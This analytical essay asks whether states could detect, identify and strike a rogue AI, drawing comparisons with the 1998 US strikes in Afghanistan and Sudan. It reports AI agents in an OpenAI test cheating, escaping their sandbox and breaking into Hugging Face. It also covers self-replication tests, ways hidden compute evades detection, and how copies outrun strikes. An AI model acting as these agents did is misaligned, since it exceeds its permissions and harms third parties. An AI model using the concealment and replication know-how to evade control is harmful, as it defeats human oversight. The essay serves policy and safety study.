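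This kind of equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A container-sized facility with 100 H100-equivalents needs only a few outdoor cooling units, which resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they still show only its exterior, and the host government can close its airspace to them.

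Small data centers are harder to recognize from above because they use the same cooling equipment as other commercial buildings. Sharper cameras would help little, since an analyst who could count every fan on the roof still might not be able to tell a data center from a supermarket.

Cooling equipment is what makes a data center visible from above, so the threshold for detection is a level of heat, and the amount of computing power that fits below it depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis needs about 0.84 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent (1,246 megawatts for 1.475 million), while the Huawei site needs about 2.1. Ten megawatts would therefore support nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's hardware and fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit into buildings that nobody can identify from above.

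Rented or hijacked machines have no physical signature of their own. A data center would look the same whoever rented its servers. A hijacked home computer may draw a few hundred watts more than usual, which can't be distinguished from the power used by other household appliances.

### The classifier behind the 10-megawatt figure

Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 tested a program that classifies sites as data centers or not. It recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, whose capacities were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

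Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). The sample also contained no missed site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the analysis does not establish the smallest size detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

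They give neither the number of large sites in the sample nor the rate at which the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. The missing error rate matters more, because a program that labeled every building a data center would also find all the large ones. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection still mainly conceptual, partly because data centers are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial buildings. But 10 megawatts seems a reasonable rough limit, because the economics of cooling towers points to about the same size without relying on Clymer's test.

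### Power use

A second way to search is to examine electricity use. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, whereas a data center's load is high and nearly constant around the clock. An electricity company could look for that pattern in its billing records.

A steady power draw of 10 megawatts is easy to see but does little to identify a hidden data center, because many other sites share it. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also draw steady power on this scale, as do cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 of these mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. At 1 megawatt the lookalikes include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges.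 At 100 kilowatts they include some of the millions of ordinary mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

A foreign government can photograph a building without permission, but it normally needs the local utility's help to obtain billing records. Power records are therefore most useful to the government of the country where the hardware is located, and least useful to a state planning a strike on a country that will not cooperate. Operators that generate their own electricity do not appear in these records.

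### Chips located and chips traced to an owner

Analysts can also estimate how much hardware could be hidden by subtracting the chips whose owners are known from the number that manufacturers have sold. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, researchers had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

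Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are attributed to China and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

The bound is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 its researchers found an error that had inflated the "other" owners category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Later that month they added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China. Even if the true remainder is far below a million, it would include more than enough chips for small sites. One percent of a million chips is enough for a 10,000-chip facility, and a container needs only 100 chips.

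Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and it does not help if a rogue AI has rented or hijacked the owner's machine. Even so, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on detecting secret data centers.

### Deliberate concealment and underwater data centers

The thresholds above apply only if the operator is not trying to hide. Operators can place hardware underground or disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment one cannot rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Concealment rarely removes every trace, however. A buried site still gives off vibration and heat, and the people who build it are potential whistleblowers. Instruments that detect vibration, sound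 or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are poorly suited to searching a country.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. Small underwater data centers exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than one percent of them failed. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. The hypothetical facility would be far larger, with 75 to 100 capsules drawing 150 to 200 megawatts through a cable from the shore.

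Heat reveals a large data center on land but would seldom reveal one at sea, because seawater would spread the heat so widely that the change at the surface would usually be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. Sound would be somewhat more useful. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but a microphone that close would generally be inside the host's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

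Building and repairing the site would be much more conspicuous. Probably only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and a limited number of known shipyards can build pressure hulls. Repairs could continue for as long as training did. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Operators fix many such faults by hand, for instance by unplugging a connector and plugging it back in, which is very difficult on the seabed.

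Teague and colleagues judge an underwater site possible but less likely than an underground or disguised one on land. Their argument about repairs is weaker for a rogue AI that already has its weights. A large training run ties thousands of chips together, so one fault can halt the whole job. Separate running copies do not depend on each other, so if one machine failed, the others would keep working. The argument about ships and shipyards still applies, and it makes the seabed an unlikely site for any adversary without a government behind it.

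### False alarms among ordinary buildings

Even an accurate detection method can produce mostly false alarms when ordinary buildings far outnumber hidden sites. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 hidden AI sites exist among 20,000 small facilities, the middle of the 10,000 to 30,000 range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for data centers above 0.1 megawatts. A test that caught 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would find 9 hidden sites and raise about 200 false alarms. Clymer's classifier performed far worse than this hypothetical test, missing all four of its small sites.

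The test would flag 9 of the 10 hidden sites (0.9 × 10) and about 200 innocent ones (0.01 × 19,990). About 1 in 23 alarms would therefore be correct (9 of 209).

The result depends heavily on how many places the searchers have to consider. For a container-sized site, they would have to consider ordinary commercial buildings, of which there are millions. The table applies the same hypothetical test to three groups of places, each containing 10 hidden sites.

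| Places searched | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large data centers | 9 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| 20,000 small facilities | 9 | about 200 | about 1 in 23 |
| 1,000,000 commercial buildings | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |

A second test would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would narrow the 209 flagged facilities to about 8 hidden sites and 2 innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with power records because they consider the two independent. This seems too optimistic for small sites. In their analysis, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets resemble hidden sites in both their chillers and their steady power load, so a building that one test wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the other.

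How much the false alarms matter depends on what a government does with them. Inspectors or police could visit 209 buildings within weeks if the host government let them in. A state that intends to use missiles could not check the buildings this way. If one good test flagged a building as a small facility, the state could be about 4 percent confident that it was one, far below the 50 percent confidence at which US officials declined to strike in Kandahar in December 1998.

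Afghanistan's training camps were easier to find than a rack of servers in a city. An obstacle course or firing range in thinly populated desert has few lookalikes nearby, so analysts had a short list of places to examine, and a crowd of recruits could not train indoors. A server rack in a city has thousands of lookalikes and may have no visible signs outside the building. A 100-megawatt data center is easier to find than a camp because it needs a substation and more than a year of construction, and its occupants cannot pack it up and leave. Anyone who reasons from the camps will therefore tend to underestimate how easily a government can find a large data center and overestimate its chances of finding a small one.

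## Telling what a suspected site is used for

A government that has found a suspicious building still has to work out what happens inside it. A photograph that reveals a training camp also shows much of what the camp is used for. It can be less clear whose recruits are training there, as with the Kashmir fighters in one of the camps that US missiles hit in August 1998.

A data center looks the same from outside whether it serves a bank or a rogue AI, and it may serve both on the same day. To justify a strike, a government would have to establish what is running there and on whose behalf. The United States faced similar problems with a medicine factory in Sudan, which it attacked on August 20, 1998, the day it also struck the Afghan camps.

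### The case against the al-Shifa factory

The al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, opened in July 1997 and employed more than 300 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. US missiles destroyed it, killing one employee and wounding eleven. US officials believed it made an ingredient of the nerve gas VX with bin Laden's money. They had also considered striking a tannery they thought he owned, but President Clinton saw little point in killing uninvolved people there without doing bin Laden serious harm. The argument for hitting al-Shifa was that it would make bin Laden less likely to have nerve gas for a later attack. That made the strike a clearer act of denial than the strikes on the camps, which were mainly an attempt to kill him.

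The main evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly taken near the plant. The CIA reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that US officials said the agent had collected the sample about two months before the attack and a laboratory had analyzed it a month later. The officials disclosed almost nothing else.

Even an accurate test would have left most of the case unproven, because the EMPTA in the soil might have come from somewhere else, or the factory might have stored the chemical without making it. Michael Barletta, a weapons researcher at the Monterey Institute in California, pointed out that finding EMPTA nearby did not prove production at the plant. Sudan circulated his study at the United Nations that December. Sudan's government had been suspected of chemical weapons work for years, but the Los Angeles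 Times (1998) noted that earlier reports had mainly concerned mustard gas and had named other sites.

Officials also seem to have counted some of the evidence twice. On August 5 Richard Clarke's staff at the White House wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan." Senior State Department officials believed they had independently received a similar verdict, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups were probably relying on the same report.

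Counting the same evidence twice can greatly inflate confidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a factory makes nerve gas, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the factory makes the gas as if it does not. The chance rises to 50 percent, because odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4. If the official then hears the same report from another department and mistakes it for new evidence, the odds become 16 to 4, or 80 percent.

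On August 11 Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programs at the National Security Council, warned National Security Adviser Sandy Berger that they needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called bin Laden's link to the plant "rather uncertain." Nine days later the president's advisers judged the evidence sufficient, though the Commission's account of that period mentions no new sample or witness. Attorney General Janet Reno had the most doubts and later recalled feeling that the "premise kept shifting."

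Berger told the Commission that he had thought about what would happen if they spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. His worry can be put as a rule. A strike is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*, where *p* is the probability that the suspicion about a site is correct, *H* is the harm that destroying the site would prevent if it is, and *C* is the total harm and expense of the strike. If *H* is a hundred times *C*, any probability above 1 percent is enough.

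A government that feared a rogue AI could justify a strike on almost any evidence by making *H* as large as it liked. If it struck every building that had a 1 percent chance of being used as suspected, it would destroy 99 buildings by mistake, on average, for each correct one. Mistaken strikes would also damage the government's credibility, which is easy to leave out of the calculation beforehand.

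### What became of the evidence

News reports began to contradict the official account within days. A US official had told reporters that the plant sold no known commercial products, that Sudanese soldiers patrolled its perimeter and that it belonged to a larger military-industrial organization. Journalists reached the site within hours of the strike, and The Independent reported that the plant did not belong to such an organization. CBS News' *Sudan Plant* described thousands of medicine bottles and pill packages in the ruins.

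The bottles disproved the claim that the plant sold no medicines, but not the claim that it made nerve gas, because a factory can do both. An independent analysis of the soil sample would have been more informative. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government refused to allow one and rejected Sudan's calls for a UN investigation.

Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda employee who had begun cooperating with the United States in 1996, later provided some support for the broader suspicion. The New York Review of Books called his testimony "partial, but nonetheless striking" corroboration that al-Qaeda had been involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. But evidence of such work somewhere in a city is only weak evidence that a particular building was used for it.

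The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment. Clinton, Vice President Gore, Berger, Clarke and George Tenet, the CIA director, told the Commission that their judgment had been right, and pointed to the soil sample. McCarthy had apparently come to agree. The notes to the Commission's report cite an April 2000 memo in which she and Clarke told Berger that, on balance, they thought the CIA's claim was valid. Outsiders could not examine the sample to settle the matter.

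The dispute made later strikes harder to justify. The Commission's staff wrote that the controversy over Sudan "shadowed" discussions of how good the intelligence on other targets had to be. In its final report, the Commission said the al-Shifa evidence had likely affected later decisions, along with the failure to kill bin Laden and the suspicion that Clinton had ordered the strikes to distract from a scandal. Berger, however, said he had not felt constrained.

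A disputed soil sample was enough for officials to strike al-Shifa in August 1998, but in December they declined to strike in Kandahar at 50 percent confidence. The comparison exaggerates how much al-Shifa increased their caution, because the risk to bystanders in Kandahar was also a reason to demand better evidence. Still, a government that destroyed the wrong data center could have similar trouble persuading its own officials or allies to trust its intelligence the next time.

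### Why a data center is more like al-Shifa than like a camp

A data center, like a medicine factory, usually has a legitimate business that could explain its appearance, while a training camp has hardly any. Evidence of that legitimate business therefore does little to rule out a hidden use. A building known to host hospital records and online shops may also have a rogue AI running on some of its machines.

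At al-Shifa, the evidence that could settle what the site was used for was a trace of a chemical, EMPTA, in the soil. The equivalent for a data center would be a record of which programs ran there, who started them and which outside machines they contacted. An attack that appears to come from a data center is about as ambiguous as the EMPTA was, because the AI may be running there or may be running elsewhere and relaying its traffic through a machine in the building.

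Shared use makes a data center harder to judge than the al-Shifa factory was. The factory had one operator, whereas a cloud company may rent machines in one building to thousands of customers, some of whom serve customers of their own. If a rogue AI rents 200 of the 20,000 chips in a data center, a government that is certain the AI is there and destroys the building would destroy 99 chips used for other work for every one the AI uses. Telling the AI's chips from the rest would require tracing it to particular machines or accounts, which satellites cannot do.

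Seeing the software might not be enough either. If the rogue AI is a copy of a model that anyone can download, it has the same weights as the copies lawful customers run, perhaps in the same building. Only its instructions and actions would distinguish it from them.

A strike could also destroy the evidence of what the site was used for. A running copy of a program is held in the chips' working memory, which is erased when the power fails. Unless disks or network records survived, the attacker might never find out whether it had hit the right target.

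The comparison with al-Shifa fits large data centers best. A small undeclared site probably has few outside customers, and inspectors who found a room of unexplained AI chips inside would have good reason for suspicion. From the street, though, it looks even more ordinary than al-Shifa did, and its owner may be hiding something unrelated, such as smuggled chips or untaxed cryptocurrency mining. With rented or hijacked machines, investigators have to find the accounts and programs that the AI is using.

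### Blaming a state or an AI

Investigators who know that an AI is behind an attack may still not know whether a government controls it. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players wanted to confront China if it was behind a cyberattack, but to cooperate with China against a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each run was a two-hour discussion in two rounds, set 12 to 18 months in the future.

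In the first round, before the players knew who the culprit was, they also considered a third possibility, that terrorists were responsible. In that case, the response might call for a broad coalition that included China. According to Smith and colleagues, not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed the players toward aggressive action. This pressure is dangerous when the right response depends on the culprit, because a government may act before it knows who the culprit is.

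The designers revealed the culprit in the second round, so the exercise shows how much depends on identification but not how anyone would achieve it. The players said they lacked ways to analyze an AI quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Although they knew little about the AI, they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

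The results suggest what a real cabinet might do but do not forecast it. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the third run had one official among its 12 players. The rest were analysts, mostly from RAND. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

### Whether owners can inspect their own machines

If a data center's owner is willing to help, investigators don't need to judge the site from something like the al-Shifa soil sample, because the owner can look at what is running. Account records, network logs and the contents of disks are far better evidence than anything an outsider can collect. The RAND players expected the US government to depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the AI.

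But an owner may have the evidence without understanding it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI, the models tried to cheat by looking for the answers online. They escaped through a flaw in a service that supplied software packages. They then used passwords and access keys found on the public internet to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories.

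OpenAI dates the break-in itself to July 11 to 13. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's later account, dates the wider attack from July 9. The main events on the way to identifying the source were as follows:

- **Late May:** An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent, meaning a model acting on its own through software tools, use an improvised message board. It also saw forbidden internet access.
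- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue.
- **July 5:** Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They shut down that copy of the service, and testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
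- **July 19:** Another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were attacking its internal systems.
- **July 20:** OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore made the connection seven days after the break-in ended and four days after the victim announced it. OpenAI was unusually well placed to understand what was happening because it had built the models, set the test and kept records of the models' reasoning. A cloud company normally knows much less about its customers' programs. The first alerts may have been easy to dismiss because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. Harmful and permitted activity again looked alike, this time to the people in charge of the machines.

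The company's knowledge of its own systems was still incomplete after July 20. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the model family mainly responsible was shut down. On July 29, they found another saved version from that family, which had been handling little traffic.

A determined search might have taken less than the week OpenAI took, because for most of that time OpenAI was not looking for Hugging Face's attacker among its own agents. Once it investigated the alert of July 19, it found the connection in about a day. The discovery could also have taken longer if the agents had stopped on July 13, because the alert came from activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the break-in. This timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report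 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13.

An uncooperative owner might discover the truth sooner than OpenAI did and conceal it. The incident doesn't show how long outsiders would then need to find out, because OpenAI informed Hugging Face the day it made the connection and the public the next day. But it does show how much cooperation helped. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name and an account the agents had used. If a company or government refused to compare such details, the victim would have only the traces it already had.

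Those traces showed more clearly that the attacker was an AI than whose AI it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not know which model powered it, and that the attack came through many short-lived computing environments and public services. One of OpenAI's agents had taken over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud platform, and launched part of the attack from there. Modal said its platform itself was not compromised. Following the traffic back to that machine and bombing the building would have hit Modal's customers and left the models running at OpenAI.

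## Moving people and copying software

Even after a government has confirmed that a rogue AI is running in a particular building, the argument from Afghanistan depends on a third premise, that the government can hit the base before its contents move. In Afghanistan the contents were people, and the missiles of August 1998 probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. A large data center cannot be moved, because its chips depend on heavy cooling equipment and megawatts of power. But an AI inside it could copy its weights to another computer over the network while the original stayed in place.

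A person is in one place at a time, so the United States could have killed bin Laden with one missile if it had known where he would be, but its information kept going out of date. Information about a rogue AI's location might stay correct for weeks, because sending a copy elsewhere does not remove the original. However, a missile could destroy the targeted chips while an identical copy kept running in another country, and the attacker might not know that the second copy existed.

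### Copying a model with a trillion parameters

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes and fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk. That is 8.4 trillion bits, which take 14 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, a modest speed for a data center. At 100 megabits a second, closer to a home connection, sending them takes about 23 hours.

In December 1998, US ships needed a few hours to fire after receiving target data. An AI with a 10-gigabit connection could send 12 copies of itself, one after another, in three hours. Faster missiles would help only if the AI waited for an attack before it started copying. It would have little reason to wait, unless a large transfer was likely to reveal it.

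Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. The weights alone need 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,050 ÷ 80 ≈ 13.1). A running copy also needs memory for the text it is processing, so 16 chips, or two standard servers of eight, is more realistic. If every H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes, a data center with 10,000 of them can hold about 625 running copies, and a container with 100 can hold six.

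These figures depend on the model's size. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would roughly double the number of copies, with some loss of quality. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions that some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would take over an hour to send at the same speed and would need at least 63 chips.

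Al-Qaeda's instructors had to train each recruit from the beginning, whereas a copied model is ready as soon as it is installed. The copy lacks what the original learned while running, but the original can pass that on in writing. In recent tests by Anthropic, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones.

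### Tests of self-replication

A fast connection is useful to a rogue AI only if the AI can gain control of a machine at the other end. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results from tests of the skills this requires. The institute divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping access to it. The test tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud company.

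The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent on 11 of the institute's 20 tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent on the same 11. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, because its tasks are simplified and a model outside the tests would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. The institute also found no evidence that models try to replicate without being prompted to.

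A model with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13). The true figure could be higher, because an AI might try again after a failure, or lower, because the models were weakest at installing copies and keeping access. Those two skills matter most to anyone planning a strike, because they determine how many places the strike would have to hit.

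*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade Research's May 2026 test, which went further by combining the break-in and the copying in one continuous task. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely available model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting 11 in which it refused. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, succeeded in 29 of 36, but it was installing a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. A rogue AI based on a company's private model would first have to steal its own weights from the company.

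In a separate run, Air and colleagues gave a single prompt to the 27-billion-parameter model on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had copied itself to a machine in the United States, the US copy had spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy had spread to India. The model file would take less than a minute to send at 10 gigabits a second, so the models probably spent most of the time breaking in and installing software. A state planning strikes would then have had four targets in four countries instead of one.

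The conditions were easy because each machine had one simple flaw, no further defenses, and a suitable chip already installed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, likened such test environments to "soft jelly." He expected much less alarming results in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

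Palisade Research also built a simulator to extrapolate from its results, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies of itself within 12 hours. The researchers present this as an upper limit because the simulation has an unlimited supply of targets. A real AI would have to find machines that were poorly defended and powerful enough to run it. The shortage of such machines would probably limit its spread much more than the time needed to send the file.

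O'Reilly's other objection, that a 100-gigabyte transfer would stand out on a company network, applies even more strongly to a terabyte. But in some of Palisade's runs, the AI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where anyone can get them, instead of sending them from its own machine. Copying such a model may involve no suspicious transfer out of the first machine, although the second must still download a large file. Destroying every copy of the file would be hopeless, since lawful users have it on their own disks. A particular copy would be rogue because of its instructions and notes, which might take up less space than a photograph.

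### One model on many small machines

A rogue AI that could not get data-center chips might try to combine weaker machines. Anthropic's researchers tested this with a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, one of Google's freely available models. Nolan reports that they split the model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model, but together the boxes ran it slowly.

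A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, by passing numbers through many layers in sequence. Engineers usually split a model by giving each machine a few layers and having it pass its results to the next machine. With 15 machines, every word requires 15 hand-overs, counting the return to the first. If each hand-over took a tenth of a second, as it can between continents, the hand-overs alone would take 1.5 seconds per word. The machines can work on several texts at once, so these delays reduce their total output less than they slow each text.

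A split copy is also fragile, because losing one machine interrupts the chain. If each box were online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together only 46 percent of the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). Spare boxes holding the same layers would help, but the AI would then need more boxes. The model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need at least 263 such boxes for its weights alone. Scattering the hardware would therefore protect a large model from missiles but make it much slower and less reliable. Small models lose less speed and reliability, which is why the warnings about everyday devices concern them.

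Anthropic's researchers tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, the only freely available model in the test to complete every step, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These objections weaken the test as evidence that such a program could spread outside a test, but they do not affect the television-box result, which concerned only whether cheap hardware could run the model.

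Anthropic expects that a program of this kind would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. At one doubling every three days, it would grow from one device to a million in two months. The company also said such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down," according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Both statements are predictions, since nobody has observed such a program in the wild.

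Training a model across scattered machines is harder than running it that way. During training, each machine calculates changes to the parameters, and the machines have to combine those changes before they continue. For the model with 1.05 trillion parameters, sending one full set of changes at a byte per parameter would take 14 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Doing so 100,000 times would take more than two and a half years. Methods that send changes less often or compress them can greatly reduce this time. Even so, a rogue AI that tried to improve itself by training would have a reason to stay in a large data center, where a government has the best chance of finding it.

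### Eradication and suppression

Eradication means removing every copy of a rogue AI, including stored files, while suppression only limits how many copies can run. Once the AI has spread to many sites, eradication requires a much higher success rate than suppression.

Suppose an attacker has a complete list of the sites and a 95 percent chance of eliminating each one, independently of the others. The chance of eliminating all of them is 60 percent for 10 sites (0.95^10) and 0.6 percent for 100 (0.95^100). The table also shows results for a 99 percent chance at each site.

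| Number of sites | Chance of eliminating all, at 95% each | Average number left | Chance of eliminating all, at 99% each | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 50 | 0.004% | 10 |

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of eliminating each of 100 sites will almost certainly fail to eradicate the AI, but will eliminate 95 sites on average. If each site were a container running six copies, the number of copies would fall from 600 to about 30. That would be a good result for an attacker who only needs to suppress the AI.

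The table assumes that strikes succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. A single cause, such as a warning that reached the AI, could make several strikes fail together. For the same average success rate, complete success and large failure would then both be more likely than in the table.

A bigger problem is that the attacker would need to know the list was complete. If it omits a single disk that holds a copy, eradication fails, however accurate the missiles are. Even an owner searching its own machines can miss something. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff at first overlooked a saved version from the model family they had reported shut down.

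Suppression may also be brief. An AI that lost 95 percent of its machines would need a little over four doublings to recover (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3). If its machines doubled in number every three days, the pace Anthropic predicts for small devices, recovery would take about two weeks. It would take longer if owners secured their machines in the meantime, or if the AI needed data-center chips and had to replace those it had lost.

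### Surviving files and surviving fighters

Supporters of forcible denial can reply that they don't need to eradicate the AI. A stored file cannot plan, send messages or copy itself without hardware to run it. If an AI were dangerous because hundreds of copies worked quickly and at once, losing each chip would also make it less dangerous.

The same argument is less convincing for trained fighters. Many of al-Qaeda's fighters escaped to Pakistan in late 2001, and any who had learned to build bombs no longer needed a camp to do it. Closing the camps cut off the supply of new fighters but did not disable those already trained. If 10,000 people had trained in Afghanistan and the United States had killed or captured 95 percent of them, 500 would still have been able to act. A rogue AI with its weights on 500 disks but no chips to run them could not act. In this respect, destroying an AI's hardware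 could achieve more than destroying a camp.

An AI that finds new hardware can recover from an attack more easily than a terrorist group can. Five hundred surviving fighters could not become 10,000 again without recruits, instructors and probably somewhere to train. If a single disk holding the AI's weights survived and was connected to a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could supply 625 running copies, perhaps within hours. The attacker therefore has to keep the AI from reaching any suitable hardware for as long as a copy of the weights exists, which could be indefinitely.

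Suppression reduces the danger from some AI activities more than others. Copies can divide up some work, such as searching thousands of networks for weaknesses. With 31 copies left out of 625, a search that had taken a day would take about 20 days, giving defenders more time to respond. A single running copy could do other kinds of harm, for example if the AI already has the password to an important system. Similarly, al-Qaeda put thousands of recruits through the camps to select a few hundred members, but small teams carried out the embassy bombings.

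Both parts of the reply also assume that the AI needs many copies of a large model. An AI that could do serious harm with a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card would be very hard to suppress, because the attacker would have to deny it almost every powerful computer.

### Vermeer's three measures with global reach

Vermeer considered what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looked for measures that might work globally and that the country could carry out alone at short notice. He left out strikes on power and computing sites because, after a brief look, he thought they would be difficult to extend worldwide. He also excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centers.

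His study therefore doesn't show that strikes would fail against an AI in a few known buildings. Vermeer thought that if a government could identify specific targets, other measures, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region, would probably be better than the nuclear option he examined.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The first measure is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage the electronics attached to them. The field can peak at 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter wire.

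Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one detonation would exceed 75 percent of its peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. At that rate, covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. The attacker would also have to space out the detonations, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next pulse depends on.

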